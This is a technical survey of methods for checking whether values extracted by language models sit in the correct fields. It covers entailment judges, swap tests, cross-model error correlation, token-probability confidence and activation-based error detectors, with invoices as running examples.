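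Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades. Their standard method, named after Fellegi and Holt, makes a record consistent by changing as few values as possible, counting changes to reliable values more heavily. Scholtus, who worked at Statistics Netherlands, explains why it handles swaps badly. Companies filling in a survey sometimes enter revenue and costs in each other's boxes. In one example, a record has financial revenue of 0, costs of 130 and a result of 130, although the result should be revenue minus costs, which is −130. Swapping revenue and costs fixes the record but changes two values. Raising revenue to 260 also makes the record consistent and changes only one value, but the company never reported that figure.

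Scholtus therefore searches for swaps and missing minus signs before using the general method. The pretax profit, which is the sum of all the results, helps to distinguish the two errors. In the sample record, it fits a result of 130 but not −130, so the program swaps revenue and costs instead of changing the sign. Over 95% of the records at Statistics Netherlands met a condition that guarantees at most one such correction.

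A general repair can make records almost perfectly consistent without any evidence that the new values are true. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (Massoli, 2026) applied one to 10,158 inconsistent records from an Italian household survey. The repair changed 29,085 cells and reduced rule violations from 16,868 to 12. Of these changes, 24,218 filled in blanks, generally with values common among consistent households in the same region. The 12 remaining violations concerned missing outside information that the program was not allowed to make up.

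Massoli notes that the final checks show that the data comply with the rules, not that they match the true values. That may be acceptable in a survey if the averages remain accurate, which would need a separate test, but each ledger entry must match what that supplier charged.

Asking a model for more answers until one passes carries the same risk. Hemmer and colleagues tried this with Pixtral-12B, which they hadn't trained for the task. With one answer per receipt, 44% of the receipts passed the rules. With 16 answers to choose from, 83% passed, but the F1 of the passing answers fell from 74.0 to 71.5. Per 100 receipts, 39 more passed, but only one more was fully correct. Aggarwal and colleagues propose repeating extraction until validation passes in a future pipeline, which could run into the same problem.

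A safer repair step rereads the page for every field in the failed rule and checks the labels next to the new values. It also keeps the original values so a reviewer can see what changed.

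## Asking a model whether the source supports the value in its field

A contract may say "Harbour acquired the goods from Northgate". This sentence has no printed label and no sum to check, and either company could go in either field. But a language model can read the sentence and judge whether Harbour is the buyer. The check works like this:

1. A program turns the extracted triple into a sentence. The record "invoice", the field "buyer" and the value "Harbour Foods" become "The buyer on this invoice is Harbour Foods."
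2. A model, often called a judge, receives the sentence with the source or an evidence span.
3. The judge decides whether the source supports the sentence, often with a score from 0 to 1.
4. The program accepts the value if the answer is yes or the score is high enough.

Researchers call the source the premise and the sentence the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if it implies that the hypothesis is true. It can also contradict the hypothesis or leave it open. The Northgate invoice contradicts "The buyer is Northgate Supply" and leaves open "The delivery date is 2 April 2026". Only entailed sentences pass, so the check can also catch a value that belongs elsewhere but was put in a field that should be empty.

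A substring check computes s(D, v), which depends only on the document D and the value v. An entailment check computes e(D, h(r, f, v)), where h is a function that generates a sentence from the record r, the field f and the value v. Swapping the buyer and seller changes that sentence, so the judge has the information needed to detect the error, though it may still miss it.

The sentence has to identify the record by something on the page, and a product name or code is safer than a row number. "The unit price of line item 1 is 200.00" only works if the judge numbers the rows the same way as the extractor.

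Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial check of this kind. The check treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as supported only if the reference texts entail all of it. In one example, the texts say that Kate Winslet starred in *Titanic*, but the claim "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" counts as unsupported because half of it is false. If one sentence covered all seven main fields of the invoice, a single wrong value would make it fail without showing which field was wrong, so it is better to write one sentence per field.

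The evidence must also show the value's role. *Quality Action Assurance* (2026) describes a system that checks examiners' statements about students in simulated clinical exams. The system gives the judge a record of who performed each action, because otherwise the judge could not detect an action credited to the wrong person. Similarly, if an evidence span contains only "Harbour Foods", the judge can only guess the company's role. For a table cell, the span should include the column header and the rest of the row.

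### Early models that matched words

A model can ignore roles even when the sentence gives them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. They took four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and asked, for example, whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50% accuracy on these swaps. BERT, the most advanced of the four, scored 0%, although it scored 84% on the standard MNLI test.

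The models behaved as if a premise entailed any sentence made from its words. This is roughly a substring check applied word by word, so it ignores the role each word plays. The training data favored this shortcut, which gave the right answer in 2,158 MNLI examples and the wrong one in only 261.

Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. Adding 30,000 examples similar to HANS largely fixed the problem, but the models didn't always learn the general rule. When the extra examples included false conclusions from passive sentences but no true ones, BERT rejected every true conclusion from a passive sentence in the test.

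A single training run can also be misleading. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
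| Roles reversed after a passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

In an example from the last row, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers". A copy's standard score gives almost no indication of how it handles swaps, so a developer who retrains a verifier has to test the new copy on swaps too.

Larger models and longer training reduced the reliance on shared words. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested models on the HANS pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. The smaller version of RoBERTa got 10% of these right after one pass through the training data and 77% after six. The larger version got 81% and 92%.

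Some of the apparent progress came from models answering "no" more often. The smaller version of BERT improved from 4% to 44% on the misleading pairs, but its accuracy on pairs with true conclusions fell from 97% to 62%. Its average was about 53%, barely better than guessing. Models also still struggled with paraphrase tests that swap words, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The best model Bandel and colleagues tested reached 56.6% accuracy on these tests.

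### How current models handle swaps

Recent judges do much better, at least when they are given the source. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, used GPT-5.2 to judge answers about meetings against the transcripts. They planted factual errors in 239 correct answers, and the judge caught 91.6% of the errors. That figure covers planted errors in general, so it doesn't measure how well the judge spots swapped roles.

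Swapped roles do matter in meetings. Khairy and colleagues found that three kinds of error together made up over 60% of the failures they saw in meeting assistants, and one of the three was crediting a statement to the wrong speaker.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than an extractor's own mistakes. On a separate set of 90 answers of varying quality, the judge found 81% of the flawed answers, and 85% of the answers it flagged were flawed.

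*SciTrue* (2026) tests models on scientific claims and the tables or charts that are supposed to support them. Some of the tables and charts have swapped contents:

| What someone swapped | Accuracy | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rows or columns | 92.5% | 53 |
| Chart legends | 88.9% | 63 |
| Chart categories | 80.4% | 23 |

Most of the remaining errors involved relabelled charts that were still internally consistent. No model could detect the relabelling from the image alone, and giving the models more text tended to reinforce the altered evidence.

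The same problem occurs when text recognition loses the page's layout, so the judge needs the page image to have a chance of finding the mistake.

Models do worse when they judge without a source. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to find errors in factual texts from memory. One of the three kinds of planted error was misattribution, in which a fact about one entity is given to another. The best model was about 84% accurate, but most scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The paper doesn't report results for misattribution separately.

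In another test, the models received full records of AI agents at work. Some records contained a software call with an argument in the wrong place, an error similar to field confusion. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, but these figures also cover errors in planning and in reading results.

A model given a source may still judge by its prior knowledge instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had models grade answers against a reference that sometimes contained the wrong entity. One reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge rejected an answer that matched this reference because the answer conflicted with its prior knowledge that the enemy was Shere Khan. On a set of science questions, swapping the wrong entity into the reference lowered grading accuracy by as much as 48 percentage points.

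What the judge model learned in training is unlikely to matter much when it checks an invoice between two obscure companies, but it could matter for an old contract that names a famous company's former chief executive, if the model learned the name of the current one.

### InFi-Check's errors by type

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, provide a more detailed breakdown. They built a test of 519 summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, about half of them with a planted error:

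1. A language model summarises an article, and a model finds the source sentences that support each sentence of the summary.
2. Three models vote on whether the support is sufficient. If it isn't, a model rewrites the sentence.
3. A model receives a type of error to introduce, makes the change and explains it.
4. GPT-4.1 filters out faulty examples. Human reviewers checked 140 of the remaining ones and found problems in only two.

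In an entity swap, the model replaces a name with another suitable name from the same article, so a substring check would pass it. The entity category also includes phrases shortened until their meaning changes, such as "net revenue attributable to the parent company" reduced to "net revenue". In another type of error, the model merges two sentences and gives both sets of actions or attributes to one subject, much like a wrong-record error.

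The main scores only give credit if the judge names the right type of error. For an extraction check, it matters more whether the judge notices any error at all. Bai and colleagues list the judges' answers in enough detail to count the faulty summaries that each one passed as correct:

| Planted error | Summaries | GPT-4o | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swapped or phrase shortened | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
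| Time, place or other circumstance swapped | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relation swapped or forecast stated as fact | 85 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Pronouns swapped or sentences merged | 64 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Order or cause reversed | 30 | 18 | 11 | 15 | 1 |
| Invented detail added | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts leave out a few missing or unreadable answers. The three general-purpose models accepted none of the invented details, but they accepted 14% to 24% of the entity errors and 37% to 60% of the reversals of order or cause. There were only 21 entity errors, so the difference between accepting 3 and accepting 5 means little.

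The version of InFi-Checker shown here has 8 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues trained it on similar examples. It missed very few errors, but it also flagged 30 of the 252 correct summaries, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. It also had the advantage that the same procedure produced its training data and the test.

When a different model planted the errors, the share of entity errors that InFi-Checker labelled correctly fell from about 90% to 71%, and from 90% to 38% for a version built on Llama. Both versions may still have flagged some of the other errors under the wrong type, but the drops are large enough that a developer should test a judge on errors from more than one source.

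Having the judge list evidence sentences seems to improve its accuracy. The full Llama version averaged 91% accuracy across the categories, compared with only 70% when Bai and colleagues trained it without this step.

Even a good judge can flag more correct values than misassigned ones. Suppose 35 of 1,000 extracted values are misassigned, and the judge catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the correct values. It will flag about 33 misassigned values and 48 correct ones. That may be fine if a person reviews the flags, but a program that deleted every flagged value would remove more correct values than wrong ones.

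### Different ways to ask

A developer can ask about the same field in several ways, and the wording affects which mistakes the judge is likely to make.

| Form | Example | What it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no claim | Does the invoice show that the buyer is Harbour Foods? | Values that don't fit the field | The question suggests an answer |
| Reverse question | What part does Harbour Foods play? | Agreement with a suggested field | A value can have several roles |
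| Forced choice | Is Harbour the buyer and Northgate the seller, or the reverse? | Reliance on shared words | Both options may be wrong |
| Fresh answer | Who is the buyer? | Influence from the extractor's answer | Both models may make the same mistake |

These advantages follow mostly from the wording. There seems to be no experiment that compares all four forms on the same extractions.

The yes-or-no claim is the simplest to automate. To reduce the number of calls, a developer can show the judge the whole record at once. A prompt in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) does this. It tells the judge to describe the evidence for each field, look for weaknesses and list any fields that appear incorrect. Asking for weaknesses should make the judge less likely to approve everything.

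Checking claims separately is not always much more accurate than making one overall judgement. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for factual errors in peer reviews by testing each premise of a comment separately, using 16 phrasings. It scored higher than a single overall judgement by GPT-5.5 on the two main types of error, but the difference was not statistically significant. For extraction, checking claims separately still shows which field failed.

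A reverse question shows the judge the value but not the field, and asks what role the value plays in the source. If the judge answers that Harbour Foods is the customer, a program compares that answer with the extracted field, which requires a rule that "customer" means "buyer" here. The question works less well for 200.00, which is both the tax and a unit price. The judge should give both roles, and the program should accept either.

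A forced choice is designed to detect swaps. The two options contain the same names and nearly the same words, so a judge that relies only on shared words has no basis for choosing between them. Even weak information about who did what could then decide the answer. This is useful because, as Denning and colleagues found, roles may have only a small influence on how a language model represents a sentence.

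The invoice's seven main fields need only five such questions: one for the parties, one for the dates and three for the pairs of amounts. Each should include a "neither" option, since otherwise the judge has to choose a wrong value when both are wrong. Judges can also favour an option because of its position, so the program should ask again with the order reversed and accept the answer only if it stays the same.

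Evidence for this form is indirect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.987 for a "contrastive" version of MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, when it had reliable evidence. The experiment tested hallucinated answers to questions, not swapped fields.

A second model can extract the value without seeing the first result. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026) uses this method to check computer-generated forms. A verifier reads each finished form, and a program compares the verifier's output with the intended answers field by field. If a required field doesn't match, the form goes back for another attempt.

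In that case the intended answers are known to be correct. In ordinary extraction, a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two models is probably wrong, and a match may mean both made the same mistake. Repeating the question can also produce a confidence score, which has the same limitation.

To avoid biasing their judge, Khairy and colleagues show it the transcript, the question and the answer, but not the reasons for choosing the question. An extraction judge could similarly be given the value without the extractor's explanation of why it is right.

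### When the judge follows the label instead of the meaning

Suppose Harbour has paid a deposit of 300.00. The invoice prints "Total 1,200.00" and, further down, "Balance due 900.00". The schema describes its "total" field as the amount still to be paid. The extractor returns 1,200.00, and the judge may approve it because the word "Total" is next to that number.

The main objection to using a language model as a judge is that it may match the field's name to a printed label without working out what the field means. Labels are usually helpful, and location checks depend on them, but here the label points to the wrong value.

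In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Ekekezie (2026) tested this with words whose meaning depends on point of view. In such a pipeline, one model writes a draft, a second criticises it, and a third revises it in response. Ekekezie wrote the first two models' parts and asked real models to decide whether the criticism was correct.

In one example, a patient's record says "Previous Dose: 15mg" and "Current Dose: 20mg". The draft proposes raising the dose to 25mg and must state the previous dose, so that the patient can return to it if there are side effects. The right answer is 20mg, the dose just before the proposed change, but a critic who follows the label will insist on 15mg.

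The experiment used 10 such examples, each in three versions. In one, the draft was right and the critic wrong. In the other two, the draft was wrong and the critic right, one with a clear explanation and one without. Six models at various levels of reasoning effort gave 12,600 verdicts. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy when the critic was right and its accuracy when the critic was wrong. A model that always agreed with the critic would score 0.5.

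GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning scored 0.156, far worse than guessing, because its verdicts tended to follow the label, whichever side that favoured. It scored 0.942 at its highest reasoning effort, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort for about 5% of the cost per verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly at two settings, but it had been used to help write the examples.

Models gave many wrong verdicts despite having thought of the correct interpretation. When the critic was right and explained why, the models still rejected the criticism 178 times. A separate model analysed the models' explanations and found that all 178 mentioned the correct interpretation, but in 176 the models followed the label anyway. When the draft was right and the critic was wrong, however, about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts did not mention the correct interpretation.

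The study tests only the word "previous", in ten invented situations, and settling a dispute is a different task from checking an extracted value. In all ten examples, the right value was also the one labelled "Current", so a model that always chose that label would get a perfect score. The high scores therefore don't prove that those models understood the situation, though the low scores are good evidence that some models follow labels.

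Ekekezie recommends stating what such words refer to at each stage. For the invoice, the claim should be "Harbour still has to pay 1,200.00", not "The total is 1,200.00". The judge then can't answer from the word "Total" alone and has to consider the deposit and the balance due.

More reasoning or a better model can also help, although the most expensive setting wasn't the most accurate. If one judge reviews another, it may help to hide the first judge's error labels, such as "hallucination" and "high risk", from the second. Doing so significantly improved balanced accuracy in 4 of the 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort, by up to 0.115.

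### When both models misread the schema

A judge that follows the schema faithfully can also approve the wrong value when the schema is unclear. If the extractor returns the subtotal of 1,000.00 for a field called only "amount", the judge may reasonably accept it, and a second extraction may return it too.

Changing the form of the question doesn't solve this. A judge given a reverse question might correctly identify 1,000.00 as the amount before tax, but that doesn't show whether the field's author wanted the amount before or after tax. A forced choice between 1,000.00 and 1,200.00 has the same problem. A judge from another company may interpret the field differently, but it has no information about the author's intention either.

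The author has to supply the missing information, either in the field's description or through worked examples. *FormStruct-Bench* gives its verifier several completed forms of the same kind with their standard answers. These can show how to interpret a field even when its name is vague.

The judge should also have an option for unclear questions. Qiu and colleagues accept "uncertain" as an answer and give it half the credit of a correct one, which discourages guessing. An extraction system could send fields marked "uncertain" to a person.

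Before extracting anything, a developer can look for ambiguous fields by giving a model the schema and a sample invoice and asking it to list every printed value that could reasonably fill each field. Any field with more than one candidate needs a clearer description.

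## Using disagreement and the extractor's own uncertainty

The checks so far compare a value with something else, such as a printed label, a total or the meaning of a sentence. A developer can also look for signs that the extractor was unsure, without writing a rule for the field. The extractor may give a different answer when it reads the same page again, or assign a low probability to the words it writes. Its internal activations may also resemble those from earlier mistakes. These signals mostly predict errors in general, and how well they detect a value in the wrong field depends on what caused the error.

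### Running the extractor twice

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs on the same page can differ. Suppose an extractor reads 1,000 invoices twice and swaps the buyer and seller on 100 of them in each run. The swaps might happen by chance, independently between runs. Or the same 100 invoices might have a layout that becomes "Seller Buyer Northgate Supply Harbour Foods" when converted to plain text, which the extractor misreads every time.

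| Cause of the swaps | Both runs right | Runs disagree | Both runs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Layout | 900 | 0 | 100 |

Each run has the same error rate whether the swaps happen by chance or because of the layout. Comparing the runs exposes 90 of the first run's 100 swaps if they happened by chance, but none if the layout caused them. More runs help only with chance errors. A majority vote over five runs would be wrong on about 9 invoices when swaps happen by chance, but still on 100 when the layout causes them. An unclear schema has the same effect as the layout, because every run will probably misread a field such as "amount" in the same way.

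Comparing runs is less likely to reveal swapped values than invented ones, even when the runs make errors independently. If two runs both invent a buyer, they will probably produce different names. But there is only one way to swap two names, so two runs that both swap them produce the same result.

When runs disagree, the pattern can show what kind of error occurred. If one run's seller is the other run's buyer and vice versa, one run has almost certainly swapped the parties. The comparison doesn't show which run is right, so a person or another check has to decide.

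*Too Consistent to Detect*, a 2025 study of language models' answers to questions, found that errors a model repeats across many runs are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and that four standard detection methods all had trouble with them. A developer can make repetition less likely by changing the input between runs, for instance by using the page image once and the recognised text once. This may stop the model from repeating an error caused by the layout, but it won't clarify an ambiguous field.

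### Adding a second model

A different model may not make the same mistakes. How much it helps depends on both models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two models that judge whether claims are true:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

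The same formula gives the chance that two extractors both swap the parties. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models have error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model makes all of the better one's errors too, both are wrong 5% of the time and disagreement exposes none of them. With a correlation of 0.25, about what they measured for models' text answers, both would be wrong 2.1% of the time and disagreement would expose 57%.

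Developers often choose a second model from another company, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models and found little benefit. They used small classifiers called probes to read the models' judgements from their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of more varied errors.

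Models also make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

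These tests all use fixed claims or questions, but there is similar evidence from extraction. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently extract 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. An orthopaedic resident compared the 384 pairs of answers with a human reference:

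| | Gemini right | Gemini partly right | Gemini wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT right | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT partly right | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT wrong | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one or two fields, but they were both wrong on 15. Some overlap is expected because some fields are harder than others. The counts don't show whether the two models gave the same wrong answers, so comparing their answers might still flag some of the 15.

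The paper recommends the pair of models partly because at least one was fully correct in 365 fields, or 95%. But the counts in its table add up to only 339, or 88%. Even when one model is right, someone still has to work out which one.

The schema has separate fields for the first and repeat operations, including the graft type and how the surgeon fixed the graft in place. These fields are easy to confuse, and the models did worst on the repeat operation, where both were fully correct in 69% of fields. However, Vivekanantha and colleagues attribute most errors to missing details, and their error categories don't distinguish values taken from the wrong operation.

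### Contradictions and consistent swaps

A developer can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking each model about both possible assignments. For the Northgate invoice, the developer would ask "Is Harbour Foods the buyer?" and "Is Northgate Supply the buyer?" A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that do so share an error.

But a model that has swapped the parties still gives consistent answers, yes for Northgate and no for Harbour. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. They tested pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. The rest involved flips, which look the same as correct answers, so contradictions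 are a poor way to find role reversals.

### Letting models see each other's answers

Some systems show each model the other models' answers and let it revise its own. Schneider, Maitra and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Scientific Information Extraction*, tried this with three models that extracted the inputs, outputs, dataset size and results from a machine-learning paper. Human experts scored the correctness of the answers from 0 to 1:

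| Model | Before seeing the others | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that correctness improved in all the models, but its figures show that Claude became less correct. Claude also returned more of the requested information after the revision, so its new error may be in something it had originally left out. Gemini's score for following instructions fell from 1.00 to 0.60 after it revised. The test used only one paper, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

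Revision can also turn a useful disagreement into agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose two models read the flattened text of the Northgate invoice and name Northgate as the buyer, while a third reads the image and correctly names Harbour. Comparing their answers would flag the field. But if the third model receives the other two answers and changes its own to match, all three name Northgate and the comparison no longer flags the field.

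Schneider and colleagues' prompt let the models update their answers but didn't ask them to justify the changes. A safer system would keep the original answers, flag any field where they differ, and require a model to cite a label or passage before it changes a value. Agreement after revision shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A common confidence score for a value with n tokens is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

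confidence = [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)] / n

This average can hide the uncertainty that matters for a misassigned value. Suppose the extractor fills the due date with "3 March 2026" and gives the tokens "3", "March" and "2026" probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99. The first token determined which of the two dates the extractor output, so the remaining tokens were almost certain. The average corresponds to a probability of 0.84 per token, which looks fairly confident. Using the lowest probability instead would give 0.60.

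The second wrong value in a swap may look even more certain. Once the extractor has written Harbour Foods as the seller, Northgate Supply is the only name left for the buyer, so it may get a high probability despite being wrong, like the confused sender and recipient in Jin and colleagues' example.

A low probability can also have a harmless cause, such as a choice between the formats "3 March 2026" and "2026-03-03". Some services show the most likely alternatives for each token, which can help distinguish uncertainty about the format from uncertainty about the date. If the main alternative to the "3" was the "2" of 2 April, the extractor was probably choosing between the dates. But many services don't provide token probabilities.

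### Cleanlab's trust scores

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* describes CONSTRUCT, a method from Cleanlab that scores the trustworthiness of each field from 0 to 1. Cleanlab sells the method, so it has a financial interest in the results.

CONSTRUCT checks the finished extraction rather than repeating it. It sends the original instructions, the document, the schema and the output to a judge model in five parallel calls, each with a different prompt.

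| Prompt | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| A | Argue why the output might be wrong, then score the whole output from 0 to 100 |
| B | Score each field from 0 to 100, with a maximum of 50 if it can't verify the value |
| C | Rate each field on a five-step scale from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0) |
| D | List every field with a possible error, however small, then score the whole output |
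| E | Assess the evidence for each field, list the doubtful ones, then rate the whole output |

Under prompts D and E, a field scores 0.1 if the judge lists it and 0.9 if the judge doesn't. The field's final score is the average of its scores under B, C, D and E. Suppose the due date is wrong, and the judge gives it 20 out of 100 under B, rates it "Uncertain" (0.25) under C, lists it under D and misses it under E. The final score is (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.36, low enough under many thresholds to send the field to a person.

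The score for the whole output averages the overall scores from A, D and E with two scores that summarise the fields under B and C. These summaries use a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. This makes sense because one wrong field makes the whole record wrong. If six fields score 1 and one scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.44, while an ordinary average would be 0.87.

Cleanlab tested the method on output from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The four datasets covered financial news, personal information in messages, insurance claims and the properties of small data tables. Cleanlab created two of these datasets and corrected the labels in the other two.

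CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on every dataset, for whole outputs and for single fields. On whole outputs, average token probability worked well for some models and badly for others. Cleanlab couldn't test it for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because token probabilities weren't available for those models. On single fields, CONSTRUCT beat a judge that scored all the fields in one call and another that used a separate call for each field. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five prompts reduced the AUROC by 3% to 6%, while adding more prompts increased it by less than 1%.

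Cleanlab names confusion between similar entities, such as several dates in one document, as a recurring extraction error. But it doesn't report detection rates by type of error, so we don't know how well CONSTRUCT catches misassigned values. In one encouraging example, an extractor took the word "sex" from a message about a "sex education seminar" and recorded it as a person's sex. A substring check would pass this, but CONSTRUCT gave the field a score of 0.05, the lowest its formula allows. It also returns a written explanation, which correctly described the problem here.

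The method only scores the top level of the schema, which is a drawback for documents with many records. If an invoice's line items form one nested list, the whole list gets a single score. A reviewer would learn that something in the list may be wrong, but would have to read the explanation or check the rows to find the swapped price. The judge also receives the same document text and schema as the extractor, so five prompts can all produce the same misreading.

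### Reading the extractor's internal state

*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ReDD, a system that builds database tables from documents and uses the extractor's activations to predict which values are wrong. Most commercial services don't give access to activations, so ReDD needs an open model, such as the Qwen3-30B-A3B used in the paper.

Suppose the model extracts "Central Hospital" as a hospital's name and writes it as two tokens. Each layer produces one list of activations, called a hidden state, for each token. For every layer, ReDD combines the two lists by taking the average and the maximum at each position. A small classifier for that layer then estimates the probability that the value is wrong. The classifiers learn from 50 extracted entries that a person or a group of stronger models marked right or wrong.

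A statistical procedure then uses another 150 labelled entries to decide which values to accept:

1. For each entry, it calculates how badly the layers' predictions fit the verdict "correct" and how badly they fit the verdict "wrong". This gives two lists of scores.
2. It groups similar lists into clusters and ranks the clusters by how rarely they contain a list for the false verdict.
3. It keeps the best clusters until they cover the true verdict for a chosen share of the entries, 85% by default.
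4. It accepts a new value only if the list for "correct" falls in one of these clusters and the list for "wrong" doesn't. Otherwise it flags the value for correction.

The full version also considers how far any single layer's prediction is from the average, since disagreement between layers often indicates an error.

Chao and colleagues tested ReDD on five collections and compared it with two simpler ways of choosing values to correct. One used agreement between repeated runs, and the other asked the model about its confidence. The table shows the accuracy after correction:

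| Documents | No correction | Repeated runs | Stated confidence | ReDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated from database tables (Spider) | 93.8% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Text generated from database tables (Bird) | 91.7% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Company and football data (Galois) | 92.6% | 93.4% | 94.6% | 98.8% |
| Medical-device filings (FDA) | 90.8% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.3% |
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 81.3% | 82.1% | 86.3% | 97.9% |

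If every flagged error was corrected, these figures imply that ReDD caught 82% to 89% of the errors, while repeated runs caught 4% to 15%. Each method also flagged about 5% to 7% of the correct values. On the contracts, repeated runs did no better than flagging values at random. These results suggest that the extractor repeated most of its errors across runs, although Chao and colleagues tested only one fixed threshold for agreement.

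According to its abstract, ReDD reduces errors from up to 30% to below 1%. The 30% is the share of rows with an error on difficult data. The table counts individual values instead, and 1.0% to 2.1% of these remain wrong after correction. Higher accuracy requires more review. On the Spider data, reviewing 9.2% of the output gave 97.5% accuracy, and reviewing 31% gave 99.8%.

The procedure may flag fewer than the targeted 85% of errors. In *Relational Deep Dive*, an earlier version of the paper, Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) give a proof that it flags at least that share if new values come from the same mix as the labelled ones. They count only labelled errors in the proof, but they also count correct values in the procedure they describe. Since most values are correct, the procedure could reach 85% while flagging few of the errors. The proof also may not apply if a new supplier's invoice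 layout makes new values differ from the labelled ones.

ReDD needs 200 labelled entries for each query. That is few for a query that returns thousands of rows but many for the medical-device filings, where queries return about 100 rows on average. Far fewer of the labelled entries are errors. At the Spider error rate, 50 random entries would include about three errors, and perhaps no swaps.

ReDD separately scores one kind of misassignment, where a passage is assigned to the wrong table. For individual values, its classifiers learn only "right" or "wrong", and the results aren't split by type of error. The hidden states could contain information about the field, because ReDD queries the model for each field separately. But without a test on swapped values, it is unclear whether the classifiers use that information.

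Human labels give ReDD one advantage over the other signals. If the extractor always returns the subtotal for a field called "amount", a person who knows that the field means the total will mark those values as wrong, and the classifiers may learn to flag them. Labels from a group of models gave almost the same accuracy in the tests. But if those models also treat "amount" as the subtotal, they will mark the wrong value as correct and train the classifiers to accept it.

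## Testing and combining checks with deliberately swapped values

Most of the detection rates above combine all kinds of error, so they don't show how well a verifier catches values in the wrong field. A swap test measures this directly. A developer takes correct extractions, swaps two values in each, and checks whether the verifier flags the error. HANS, the collection of sentence pairs about doctors and lawyers, was an early test of this kind.

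### Running the test

1. Collect extractions that a person has compared with the source and found correct.
2. Copy each record and exchange two values of the same type. To imitate field confusion, exchange two fields of one record, such as the invoice date and the due date. To imitate a wrong-record error, exchange the same field between two records, such as the unit prices of two line items.
3. Leave the document and all the other values as they were.
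4. Confirm that the copy is really wrong.
5. Run the verifier on the original and the copy with the same settings.

Step 4 matters because some swaps do no harm. If both line items cost 150.00, swapping their prices changes nothing. Swapping both the prices and the quantities only changes the order of the two lines.

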